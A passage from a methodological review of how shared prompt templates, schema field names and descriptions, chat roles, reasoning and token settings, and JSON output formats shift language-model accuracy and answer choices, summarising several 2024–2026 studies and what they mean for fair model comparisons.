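With 43 personas and only five models, persona has more chances to fit the data by accident. When Roytburg and Ippolito tested the predictions on held-out data, the model's share barely changed, at 7%, 15% and 32%. Persona's share was 7% with two models and 3% with three, and with four models its predictions were worse than guessing the average.

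The rotation makes this good evidence that the models themselves affected how much attention an agent got. The sizes of the shares are less general because they depend on how different the chosen personas and models were, and more extreme personas would probably have explained a larger share. The rise from 10% to 32% may also partly reflect which models shared a network. gpt-oss attracted the most comments and Magistral among the fewest, and the two were in the same network in a tenth of the two-model runs, three-tenths of the three-model runs and all 24 four-model runs.

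The result also depends on the network's rules. A balancing rule temporarily stopped a model's agents from posting once they had written more than their share. In a test without it, agents running on GLM-4 posted far more than the others and drew the most comments. In the three-model version of that test, gpt-oss went from receiving 27% more comments than random mixing would produce to receiving 52% fewer. So gpt-oss's advantage was in comments per post, and a different measure of popularity would have favored a different model.

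The advantage came largely from the length and style of the models' posts. Once the analysis included these, knowing which model wrote a post added almost nothing to the prediction. Adjusting for length alone roughly halved gpt-oss's lead in the four-model runs. Although the models shared a persona prompt, their writing habits differed enough that a classifier could identify the model behind a post 92% of the time.

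Every agent in these simulations acted through the same tool calls, which are a kind of structured output, so the differences between models could still be specific to that format.

### When the same text is a different instruction

All five models received the same persona prompt, which began with "/no_think". In Qwen3, this switch turns off reasoning before an answer. The other four models have no such switch, so for them it was stray text.

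Ordinary sentences can also have uneven effects, depending on where they appear. A schema can include a description of each field, and developers often treat these descriptions as labels for human readers. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, tested whether models treat them as instructions. Models sorted 48 short workplace messages by argument structure, such as whether the conclusion came before the reason. The four categories had nonsense names such as "tomil", so a model could only do the task by reading the definitions. Without them, most models scored close to the 25% expected by chance.

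Lin moved the same definitions between the schema's descriptions and the system prompt, the message that sets out general instructions before the user's request. In another condition, the system prompt had the right definitions while the schema had the same definitions attached to the wrong categories. She ran every condition five times on ten configurations of GPT and Claude models. These are the accuracies with reasoning turned off:

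| Model | Definitions in schema | Definitions in system prompt | Right in prompt, wrong in schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.1% | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.8% | 52.5% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.9% | 83.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 93.3% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 did worse with the definitions in the schema than in the system prompt, while the Claude models hardly changed. As a result, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat GPT-4.1 by 5.8 points with the definitions in the schema but lost by 5.8 points with them in the system prompt. A researcher could use either arrangement for both models and truthfully report that both received identical text.

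The conflict condition shows how much weight each model gave the schema. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 largely ignored the schema's wrong definitions. Haiku fell far below chance, as expected if it usually followed the schema over the prompt. GPT-5.5 had perfect scores with the definitions in either position, but it lost 27 points when the prompt and schema conflicted. Equal scores without a conflict therefore don't show that a model weighs the prompt and schema equally.

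Placement within the prompt mattered less for most models, and Lin calls these effects minor. But GPT-5.4 lost 12.5 points when the definitions in its system prompt appeared as a block of JSON instead of prose, slightly more than it lost when they moved to the schema.

The study is small. The five repeats used the same 48 messages, so they show that the results are stable for those messages, but a lead of six points could change with a new set. The schema had a single answer field. In further experiments with several fields, Lin found no reliable effect of placement in either direction, so the result can't be applied directly to a long form like TriEx's.

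Field names can also act as instructions. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) tested seven small open models on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test. Each answer had a reasoning field and a result field. The reasoning field was called either "steps" or "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". The software forced the model to write the chosen name before the reasoning.

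The name appeared in two places, the description of the format in the prompt and the schema that the software enforced. Le tested all four combinations:

| Model | "steps" in both | Long name enforced only | Long name in prompt only | Long name in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1% | 79.4% | 77.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 89.1% | 84.2% | 88.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5% | 48.5% | 63.5% | 68.5% |
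| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 76.4% | 82.2% | 82.8% |

Changing only the enforced name raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 7.8 points and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's by 12.1, which widened the gap between them from 21 points to 41. The change also reversed the ranking of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. The effect was larger than the sampling error for all seven models. On harder problems from the Math500 test, the effect was clear in only two of the seven models, and both did worse.

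The largest loss probably came partly from a mismatch between the prompt and the enforced name. When only the enforced name changed, the prompt told the model to write "steps" but the software made it write something else. When the prompt and the software both used the long name, six of the seven models scored 3 to 14 points higher than with "steps", and Qwen2.5-3B scored 2 points lower. A careful researcher would avoid the mismatch, but changing the field name would still help some models much more than others.

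TriEx's field names and menus could work in the same way. A goal called "minimize_loss" might make one model more cautious and leave another unaffected. Neither Lin nor Le tested choices without a right answer, so this is only a possibility.

### What a shared template leaves free

A template fixes the words a researcher writes, but the software that delivers them, the limit on how long the model can think, the sampling settings, and the way the provider enforces the format can still vary.

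Before a model reads a prompt, software wraps it in markers that show whether each part comes from the system, the user or a tool. These chat formats differ between models, and so does the weight models give to each kind of message. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions and recorded which one they followed. In every Qwen model, an instruction in the opening system message lost most of its conflicts with later messages. In gpt-oss, where the instruction went into the equivalent "developer" message, it won most of the conflicts in which the model acted. Some arrangements weren't possible for every model, because Qwen 3.5's chat format rejects a system message that doesn't come first. The study tested contradictory instructions, so these differences should affect a consistent template less. But contradictions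 are easy to write by accident, such as by asking for a brief answer at the top of a prompt and a full explanation at the bottom.

Reasoning settings can matter more than the wording. With the definitions in the schema, GPT-5.4 scored 80% in Lin's test without reasoning and 100% with a medium amount. In the social network simulations, Qwen3 ran with reasoning turned off, whereas gpt-oss, as Laddha and colleagues note, always reasons. Reasoning may therefore account for part of the difference between those two models. TriEx's table of settings gives one temperature for all six models but lists no reasoning setting.

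Under a token limit, a model's reasoning may use up space that its answer needs. Mehmetcik allowed DeepSeek-R1 4,096 tokens to make room for its reasoning and the other five models 800. A single limit would not clearly have been fairer, since it could have cut off DeepSeek-R1 before it reached its statement.

Even running every model at the same temperature doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Mehmetcik tried a temperature of zero, at which a model always picks its most probable token, but several models began repeating themselves, so he used 0.7. In Le's experiment, the longer enforced name raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by 6.4 points at a temperature of zero and lowered it by 13.4 points at 0.8. If a researcher leaves the temperature at each provider's default, differences in sampling can be mistaken for differences in judgment.

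Providers also implement structured output differently. One may use constrained decoding while another only asks the model for the format, so some models may need more retries than others. Such differences also arise when researchers run the models themselves. Roytburg and Ippolito's listed simulation settings require Qwen3, gpt-oss and GLM-4 to make a tool call on each turn, but include no such requirement for Magistral or Gemma. The settings also specify different tool-call parsers for different models.

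Some differences come from the serving software, which can save time by storing the intermediate results of reading a passage and reusing them when the passage appears again. In *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a shortcut that reuses these results even when the text before the passage has changed. A small Llama model chose the best of four candidate answers at temperature zero. On general-knowledge questions, its accuracy was about the same with the simplest version of the shortcut (49%) as with a full reading (45%). But given the same prompt and candidates, the model picked the same answer under both methods only 31% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from picking at random.

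Researchers can't equalize all of these settings, and for some questions they shouldn't try. If a company wants to know how two services behave as sold, the default temperature and how each service enforces a schema are part of what it is buying. If the claim is about the models themselves, those settings could also explain any difference in the results, so the researcher has to match, vary or at least report them.

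### One common template or one tuned to each model

If the same prompt suits some models better than others, one remedy is to find the best prompt for each. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Optimization before Evaluation* when choosing a model for an application. Companies routinely adjust their prompts to the model they use, so a test with one fixed prompt measures a setup they will never deploy.

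Let S(A, P) be model A's average score with a common prompt P, and let P_A be the prompt tuned for A. The gap between two models after tuning is then

S(A, P_A) − S(B, P_B) = [S(A, P) − S(B, P)] + [gain of A − gain of B]

where each model's gain is the improvement that tuning brings. The common template measures only the first bracket. Tuning adds the second, which depends on the models but also on who did the tuning and how hard they tried.

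The second bracket can be large. Sadjoli and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the instructions for five models on eight tasks, then compared the rankings before and after. The average rank correlation was 0.23, so only about six in ten pairs of models kept their order, compared with five in ten expected by chance. On GSM8K, an open model with 8 billion parameters moved to first place. But they tuned each prompt only once, and models with nearly equal scores can swap places by chance, so some of the changes in ranking may be noise.

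Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, compared six models on seven benchmarks and found that the rankings changed on five of them when each model used its best prompt instead of a standard one. On a test of medical calculations, OpenAI's o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34.0% to 21.0% with the standard prompt. With the best prompt for each, Claude led 35.3% to 34.7%. The researchers chose the best of five prompting methods by its score on the test itself, which slightly inflates every model's score.

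Their results also suggest that much of the problem was a poor shared template. Asking every model to reason step by step raised the average score from 61.4% to 66.2%, and methods that searched for better instructions or examples added almost nothing more. On the medical calculations, that request alone put Claude ahead. o3 Mini reasons before answering even when not asked to, so a standard prompt that didn't ask for reasoning had given it an advantage.

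Tuning prompts for each model can also make a comparison unfair. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and comparison, with about 40 prompts for each task. Choosing the prompts selectively could put any of the six in first place, including models that came last with the default prompt. Anyone who tunes prompts more carefully for their own model than for its rivals can unintentionally get much the same result.

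A common template can hide the same bias if its author developed it on one model. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) took prompts tuned for seven models on chess puzzles and tried them on other models. Of 49 combinations, 31 raised the new model's score, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had helped its own model more than any other prompt did, but it lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. A researcher who drafts a template by trial and error on one model may be doing the same kind of tuning by hand.

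One compromise is to choose the common template based on how all the models perform with it. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares children with models that read images, tried eight prompts on five small models and six tasks. The researchers looked for the prompt with the highest minimum score across the models, and on four of the six tasks this was a short prompt that asked for JSON. This method avoids a template that makes one model fail, but the chosen template may still suit some models better than others.

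A common template shows how models differ on one particular prompt, which is what a company needs to know if it plans to swap models without rewriting its prompts. Templates tuned for each model show which model performs best after a given amount of work on the prompt, provided every model gets the same amount.

Tuning each model's prompt is harder to justify when the subject is how models decide. Tuning needs a score to improve, and poker has no correct rate of folding to serve as a target. Tuning for winnings would measure how well each model can be made to play, and tuning for caution would create the trait under study. A researcher could still adjust each prompt until the model correctly reports the pot and the amount to call and fills in every field, then stop changing it before looking at any decisions. That would prevent some misreadings, but the adjusted wording could affect how often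 a model folds, so the comparison would still need more than one version of the prompt.

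## How a request for JSON changes reasoning and accuracy

Asking for JSON can make a model reason worse, but published estimates of the loss in accuracy range from nothing to more than 50 percentage points. Most of these estimates come from mathematics, logic and science questions, where every answer is either right or wrong. Often one model loses a lot of accuracy while another loses none, which distorts comparisons between them in a way that an equal loss would not.

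### The 2024 dispute

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models on three reasoning tasks: solving school mathematics problems from GSM8K, tracking objects as people swap them, and joining the last letters of several names. The models answered in ordinary text or in a data format such as JSON, with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. The researchers used nine versions of each prompt because small changes in wording can affect scores.

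On the school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 76.6% when answering in text and 49.3% in JSON, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89% in both. The gap between the two models grew from 13 points to 40. Claude 3 Haiku fell the most, from 86.5% to 23.4%, but 60% of its JSON answers had parsing errors, so the drop is poor evidence that its mathematics got worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost no parsing errors, and its score returned to 74.7% when the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields.

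JSON also helped on some tasks. Gemini's score on the letters task rose from 65% to 77%. When it had to pick a diagnosis from 49 diseases, it was right 42% of the time in text and 85% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that a tighter format narrows the possible answers, which helps with classification and hinders reasoning.

The best-known reply, Will Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, came from dottxt, which develops constrained-decoding software and so has an interest in the outcome. Kurt argued that the prompts were not equivalent. The JSON-mode prompt for the letters task told Llama 3 8B that it "must use the tool", but didn't describe a tool, mention JSON or list any fields. Kurt wrote a new prompt with the field names and a worked example. In his reruns, Llama scored 77% without constrained decoding and 78% with it on the school mathematics, 73% and 77% on the letters, and 41% and 44%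 on the swapped objects.

Kurt was right about that prompt, but his reruns don't settle whether asking for JSON changes accuracy. Both of his scores on the letters task came from a prompt that asked for JSON, and only the enforcement differed. The four-point gain amounts to only six questions out of 150. His best score with a plain-text prompt and no enforcement was 66%, but his JSON prompt changed the instructions as well as the format, so comparing text with JSON has the same flaw he objected to. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 27-point drop occurred with the format requests, which did list the fields, so his complaint about missing fields doesn't apply to it.

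### Reasoning before the answer

The worst JSON-mode scores had a simpler cause, the order of the fields. On the letters task, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field every time and scored 1.8%, compared with 56.7% when it responded in text.

A model that puts its answer in the first field can't use the reasoning in the second, because it hasn't written it yet. It has to produce the joined letters straight from the question, and anything it writes afterward can only justify them. If two models receive the same request and one puts its answer first, only the other can work through the problem in writing before answering. Likewise, a poker form with the action at the top would record the choice each model made before writing out any reasoning.

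Leaving out the reasoning field can similarly lower accuracy. Fan asked four models to solve hard competition mathematics problems and return only a JSON object containing the answer. GPT-4o scored 17.0% and GPT-4o-mini scored 53.7%. With a reasoning field before the answer, they scored 58.7% and 58.3%. Omitting that field therefore changed a near tie into a 37-point lead for the smaller model. GPT-4o may have returned only the JSON object, as instructed, while GPT-4o-mini did some working outside it, which Fan's scoring would have allowed.

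Instructions about style can also lead a model to answer before it reasons. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With a short prompt that told it to work through the situation and the task first, the model was right in all 20 trials. When Jo put the same instructions inside the long prompt of an interview-coaching product, which also told the model to lead with specifics, it was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another. One response began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash. The two prompts differed in many ways, so order may not account for every failure, but in that response the model clearly committed to an answer too early.

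### Matched prompts and a mostly null result

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, took more care to make the prompts equivalent. They wrote one instruction, to give the reasoning and then the answer, and converted it into plain text, JSON, XML and YAML. They also repeated each test with five personas, such as a detective or a chef, to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the other instructions. They tested GPT-4o on questions from eight datasets and found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

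Those 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons (eight datasets in three formats), each counted at two levels of statistical significance. At the looser level, three of the 24 showed an effect of format, and chance alone would produce two or three. One of the three was an improvement, from 94.0% to 97.7% on the letters task in YAML. The results are consistent with format making no difference to GPT-4o on these tasks.

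However, several of the tasks could hardly have revealed a loss. GPT-4o scored 95.4% on the school mathematics in text and 95.1% in JSON, which leaves little room for a difference to show. On a set of yes-or-no questions about credit decisions, it scored 48% in text, about what guessing would give. Another dataset had only 40 questions, so a rise from 25% to 33% wasn't statistically significant.

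The researchers found large effects in other models using the same method. On the object-tracking task, GPT-4.1 fell from 98.5% in text to 85.9% in JSON, while GPT-4o fell from 99.2% to 96.5%, so GPT-4o's lead grew from less than one point to more than ten. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 84.1% to 60.3% on the school mathematics, even after the researchers excluded questions where it broke the format. The figure of 43 in 48 therefore applies to GPT-4o and doesn't carry over to its successor, GPT-4.1.

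### Ten models and four formats

Lee and colleagues ran the broadest test so far, giving ten models competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing tasks. The models answered either freely or in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. For the reasoning tasks, the structured formats were simple, with a place for the reasoning followed by a place for the answer.

The six open-weight models, three reasoning tasks and four formats, with and without constrained decoding, give 144 comparisons with freeform answers. Accuracy fell significantly in 72 of them and rose significantly in 4. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results, split between losses and gains. Most of the losses were in mathematics (40 of 48 comparisons) and logic (26 of 48). Accuracy fell significantly in only 6 of the 48 science comparisons, but the science test had 198 questions and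 the others had 500, so a loss of the same size was harder to detect. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the request for a format and little to constrained decoding, whereas Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, blames constrained decoding.

The losses were uneven enough to separate models that otherwise scored about the same. On the science questions, Nemotron 3 Nano and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 scored 53.9% and 53.7% in freeform answers, but about 40% and 49% when the prompt asked for JSON.

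Three of the four closed models showed no such loss. With the request alone, the average score of Claude Haiku 4.5 rose by 1.2 points, and those of Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano rose by 2.5 points each. The score of the older GPT-5-nano fell by 5.2 points. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models avoid the loss because of specific training on structured output, better training in general or their size.

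Freeform answers understated what OLMo 3.1 could do on the logic puzzles. It led Qwen3-32B by 8 points in freeform and by 18 when the prompt asked for JSON. Part of the change came from Qwen, which lost accuracy in JSON. But OLMo also gained, because 16% of its freeform answers were guesses without any reasoning, and the JSON form's reasoning field made it reason through some of the work.

Lee and colleagues link the losses in accuracy to answer length. In about 110,000 pairs of answers, the structured one was shorter 71% of the time. When the freeform answer was correct, the structured one was least often wrong if the two were about the same length, and was wrong more than 40% of the time if it was far shorter or far longer. This fits the idea that a structured format makes models skip steps, but it's weak evidence of a cause. The models answered each question once at a temperature of 1.0,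 so some answers would have changed on a rerun in the same format, and harder questions may produce both more changes and bigger differences in length.

### Answering first and formatting afterwards

If models lose accuracy because they reason and format at the same time, separating the two steps should help. Lee and colleagues first asked each open model the question without mentioning a format. In a second call, they gave the model its own answer and asked it to put that answer into the required format. Compared with answering directly in the format, this raised accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2. In mathematics, Qwen3-32B scored about 7 points below its freeform score when it answered directly in the format, and 2 points above it with two steps. Tam and colleagues had similarly found in 2024 that two-step scores were nearly identical to text scores for most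 models.

The second step doesn't always copy the answer faithfully. On the science questions, two-step scores were higher than freeform scores by 7 points for Qwen3-8B and 8 for OLMo 3.1. Copying can't correct a wrong answer, so either the models revised some answers or the scoring program found correct answers it had missed in the freeform prose. But with one LaTeX prompt, Qwen3-8B's two-step score on the logic puzzles was 36 points below its freeform score.

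The two-step method also helped with writing. On essays and other pieces graded by a language model, asking for LaTeX cut Qwen3-8B's grade from 51.5% to 37.8%, while the two-step method scored 45.4%. Removing the LaTeX commands before grading recovered only a few points, so the lower grade was mostly due to worse prose rather than the markup.

Two calls use roughly twice as many tokens. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose a version with one call. The model reasons freely until it writes a trigger token, and the software then switches to structured output.

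Researchers can compare models by having them answer in prose and then converting the answers to JSON. This produces scores that a program can read without making the models reason in JSON. But the models make their choices in prose, so the results can't be used to predict how they will behave in a product that makes them decide in JSON.

### A long form on hard mathematics

Fan's main JSON form turned a near-tie between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the hardest competition problems into a 36-point gap. Haiku's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, while Sonnet's stayed at about 89%.

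The form was much longer than the two-field forms in the other studies. Before answering, the model had to restate the problem, classify it, estimate its difficulty and list every known value with its unit and role. It then had to name a strategy and its likely pitfalls. For each step of the solution, it had to give a description, an operation, inputs, a result, a unit and a check. After the last step, it had to give a second method of verification.

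A prompt this demanding might lower accuracy in any format. To test this, Fan wrote a prose version that asked for the same content under plain headings. Sonnet scored 89.0% with it, and Haiku scored 80.7%. By this comparison, the extra demands lowered Haiku's score by 8 points and the JSON lowered it by another 28. For GPT-4o-mini, the extra demands lowered the score by 9 points and the JSON by another 19.

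But all the answers had a limit of 2,048 tokens, and JSON uses more tokens than prose because the model has to write field names and punctuation at every step. Haiku hit the limit in 49 of 100 JSON answers, and 45 of those were wrong. When Fan raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, Haiku scored 81.7%. At 8,192 it scored 84.0%, which recovers 87% of the loss and is higher than its prose score under the original limit. JSON itself may account for very little of the 28-point loss, but Fan would need a prose score at the higher limit to show how much.

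Token limits can greatly change accuracy even when the format stays the same. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on the GSM8K problems, changing only the token limit. The model scored 51.6% with a limit of 256 tokens and 92.0% with a limit of 512.

The token limit affected Haiku but not Sonnet because Haiku writes much longer answers. On 77 problems that both models solved in freeform, the median answer was 94 tokens for Sonnet and 665 for Haiku. Adding a long form to Haiku's already long answers pushed many of them over the limit.

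Of the 35 problems that Haiku solved in freeform but missed in JSON, Fan classed 20 as omitted reasoning. Most of that reasoning was probably missing because Haiku ran out of tokens, rather than because, as Fan suggests, it cut its derivations short to fill in the fields. Haiku got about 47 problems wrong in JSON, and 45 of those answers hit the token limit, so it can't have finished more than a few of the 35.

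Fan also tried a delayed format, in which the model solved the problem in plain language and then put the solution into JSON within the same response. Haiku scored 82.0% with this format, compared with 54.3% for the long form and 89.0% for freeform in the same set of runs. The delayed format therefore recovered about 80% of Haiku's drop from freeform to the long form, and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's.

The delayed prompt, however, asked for a much shorter form, with a restatement, a list of steps and an answer. So the recovery could come from the delay or from the smaller form. Fan's tests of four forms help to separate the two:

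| Model | Freeform | Reasoning and answer | Approach, steps and answer | Long form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

Haiku matched its freeform score with the medium form and no delay, so a shorter form is enough to explain its recovery. GPT-4o-mini lost 12 points with the medium form but only 3 with the delayed format, so the delay probably helped that model.

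The table also shows that no model lost more than a point when the JSON had just two fields, so the larger losses came from the long form rather than from JSON itself.

### Artifact or ability

If the question is which model is better at mathematics, most of the gap between Sonnet and Haiku is an artifact. Haiku can solve these problems, and with enough tokens it can solve nearly all of them in the required form. The 4.7 points still missing at 8,192 tokens are close to the variation between runs. But for a company that needs this form and can't use more than 2,048 tokens, Haiku's long answers are a real drawback.

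Even that conclusion depends on Sonnet's original score of 93% with the long form. When Fan later repeated the test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, only a few points above Haiku. Fan blames a change in the provider's service, since Sonnet's scores with freeform answers and the shorter forms stayed stable. That may be right, but a change that lowers only the long-form scores still makes the model more sensitive to the form. Anyone who repeated the comparison then would have found much the same weakness in both models.

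GPT-4o-mini is better evidence that models really differ in their ability to reason while formatting. It never hit the token limit, and raising the limit to 8,192 only moved its long-form score from 34% to 36%. In Fan's main runs, it scored higher than GPT-4o in freeform (62.3% to 56.2%) but lower in the long form (34.3% to 44.0%). The runs in the table above show the same reversal, but smaller. So GPT-4o-mini seems to be at least as good at the mathematics but worse at doing it inside a long form. A researcher with only the JSON scores would mistake this for a difference in mathematical ability.

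Fan argues that keeping track of brackets, field names and types competes with the mathematics for a model's capacity, and that a model that can solve the problems easily has enough for both. This is plausible for GPT-4o-mini, which scored 19 points lower when it had to give the same content in JSON instead of prose. That comparison shows that the JSON format lowered the score, but not that competition for capacity was the reason.

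### Why some tests find large losses and others find none

Haiku 4.5 appears in both of the 2026 studies, with no loss in one and a 36-point loss in the other. The first row below is from Lee and colleagues and the rest are from Fan. (The freeform score in the last row comes from the lower limit, which none of Haiku's freeform answers reached.)

| Mathematics problems | Form | Token limit | Freeform | JSON |
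|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Reasoning and answer | 8,192 | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| Competition, hardest level | Reasoning and answer | 2,048 | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Competition, hardest level | Long form | 2,048 | 88.7% | 52.5% |
| Competition, hardest level | Long form | 8,192 | 88.7% | 84.0% |

The studies are consistent with each other. Haiku handles a short form well even on the hardest problems, and it loses a lot of accuracy only when the form is long and the limit is low.

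Difficulty matters more for other models. On GSM8K, where Fan's four models scored at least 90% in freeform, the long form changed no model's score by more than 4 points, but GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points on the hardest competition problems. Problems can also be too hard to show a loss. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 28.8% of 500 very difficult mathematics questions in freeform. It got 41 questions right only in freeform and 40 right only in JSON, so its total barely changed even though its results differed on 81 questions. On AIME, a high-school olympiad qualifier of intermediate difficulty, Opus fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a net change of seven problems that could be due to chance.

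These results help explain why Yuan and colleagues found so little effect with GPT-4o, which scored near the ceiling on several of their tasks and had only two fields to fill in. Difficulty does not fully explain the losses, though, because GPT-4o lost nothing on the hardest competition problems when the form was short, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 24 points on school mathematics with the same kind of form. Some models seem to be worse at answering in a form than others. The subject can matter too. Fan's long form lowered Haiku's score on physics by 13 points but raised its score on law by 15, perhaps because it made the model consider each option in turn.

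Thinking settings account for much of the remaining disagreement. Many recent models can reason in a hidden scratchpad before they begin the visible answer, which separates reasoning from formatting without a second call. In Lee and colleagues' main tests, which had thinking off, Qwen3-8B lost 9 points in mathematics when the prompt asked for JSON. With thinking on, it scored 2 points higher in JSON than in freeform. Most of the other open models also lost little or nothing on the reasoning tasks with thinking on. Yuan and colleagues found no effect of format on o3, which always reasons before it answers. Thinking didn't prevent losses on the writing tasks, where Qwen3-32B scored 6.8 points lower in LaTeX without thinking and 8.4 points lower with it.

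If one model thinks before writing its JSON and another doesn't, the comparison will favor the first. Turning thinking on for both helps only if the token limit leaves room for it. In Verma's tests, Qwen3-8B scored 8.4% with thinking on and a limit of 256 tokens. It typically used all 256 tokens for thinking and never began its answer.

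## How formats change choices that have no right answer

Accuracy tests can't measure how formats affect preferences, opinions and strategies, because these have no answer key. If a model folds a pair of nines in JSON and calls in prose, neither choice counts as a mistake, so an accuracy score wouldn't show the change. Accuracy results may not even roughly predict how much a format affects these choices. Several newer models kept their accuracy in short forms, perhaps because a capable model can reach the one correct answer in any format. When several answers are equally good, a slight influence from the format may change the choice. Conversely, a long form that lowers a mathematics score by using up tokens may have no effect on an opinion that takes one word.

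### Naming a tree in chat and in JSON

In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Tapan Parikh used the short prompt "Pick a word" and thirty others like "Name a tree". Each model answered every prompt four times in plain chat, where the prompt asked for one word only, and four times in JSON, where it asked for an object with a single "word" field. The JSON format was requested only in the prompt. Hundreds of trees would be acceptable answers, so the test measures which good answer a model picks.

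Parikh scored the answers by answer-choice surprisal, which measures how unusual a model's answers are among those of the other models. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, defines it for a single answer as

surprisal = −log₂((n + 1) / (N + V))

N is the number of answers the other models gave to the same prompt, n is how many of those match the answer being scored, and V is the number of different answers across all the models. The added 1 and V keep the score finite when no other model gave the answer.

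Suppose the other 43 models gave 172 answers to "Name a fruit", and there were 20 different fruits in all. If 95 of the 172 answers were "apple", that answer scores −log₂(96/192), or 1 bit. If 23 were "mango", it scores −log₂(24/192), or 3 bits. A fruit that no other model named scores about 7.6 bits. A model that said "apple" three times and "mango" once would average 1.5 bits. Each extra bit means the answer is half as likely among the other models. A model's overall score is its average over all the prompts, with chat answers scored against chat answers and JSON against JSON.

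The average for the 44 models fell from 1.80 bits in chat to 1.58 in JSON, so a typical answer became about 16% more common among the other models' answers. On "Pick a word", "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64% of answers, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

Only six models individually moved by a significant amount, all towards the common answers: DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the other 38 may have moved too, since four answers per prompt give a noisy score for any one model. Hermes 4 fell by 0.91 bits, almost as much as GPT-4o-mini, but the change was not significant because its answers vary so much between runs.

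Parikh found little sign that providers had caused the drop by quietly lowering the temperature for requests that look like JSON. The number of different answers a model gave, divided by the number of times it answered, averaged 0.42 in chat and 0.39 in JSON.

### Differences that JSON hides and creates

DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell from 2.63 bits in chat to 1.32 in JSON. Claude Sonnet 5 already gave common answers, and its score fell by only 0.05 bits, so the gap between the two models shrank by 1.26 bits. High scores are partly due to luck and tend to fall when measured again, but Parikh calculated that this would account for only about 0.05 bits of DeepSeek's drop.

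Some of the variety that JSON hid came from differences between runs rather than a consistent tendency to give unusual answers. DeepSeek repeated answers across runs more often in JSON than in chat. Its chat score also fell from 3.23 to 2.03 bits when Parikh set the temperature to zero in a later version of the census, which covered 105 models and 96 prompts.

JSON can also create a difference between models that agree in chat. Parikh selected 144 cases in which a model had repeatedly given an unusual answer in chat, and reran every case 20 times in each format. In chat, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5 both gave "mango" for "Name a fruit" every time. In JSON, Terra gave "apple" all 20 times and Fable gave "mango" 19 times, a difference too large for random variation between runs to explain.

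Of the 144 unusual answers, 76 became significantly more or less frequent in JSON. Parikh selected these cases for being unusual, and an unusual answer has more room to shift towards the common one, so this result doesn't show that JSON changes half of all choices. But JSON also introduced unusual answers. When asked for a color, Fable always answered "cerulean" in JSON but never in chat.

A model's surprisal can also rise when its own answers have barely changed. Llama 4 Maverick's surprisal rose the most, by 0.56 bits, although its answers changed less than those of most models. It rose because the other models had converged on answers that Maverick doesn't give. Comparing each model's JSON answers with its own chat answers, as Parikh also did, avoids this problem.

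### Square brackets and the one-word limit

XML lowered surprisal about as much as JSON did. YAML and CSV had no reliable effect after Parikh excluded models whose invalid CSV made them look more diverse than they were. Asking for the answer in square brackets raised surprisal by 0.13 bits, so the models became slightly less alike.

The bracket result counts against the idea that any required structure pushes models towards the same answers. Parikh suggests that JSON and XML do so because companies train models to use these formats when they call software tools. For the brackets, he guesses that an empty slot may look like an invitation to be playful. He tried only one wording for each format, so some of the differences could come from the wording. Enforcing the JSON schema had little effect beyond that of asking for it. Among the 36 models that supported enforcement, average surprisal was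 1.56 bits with the request alone and 1.53 with enforcement.

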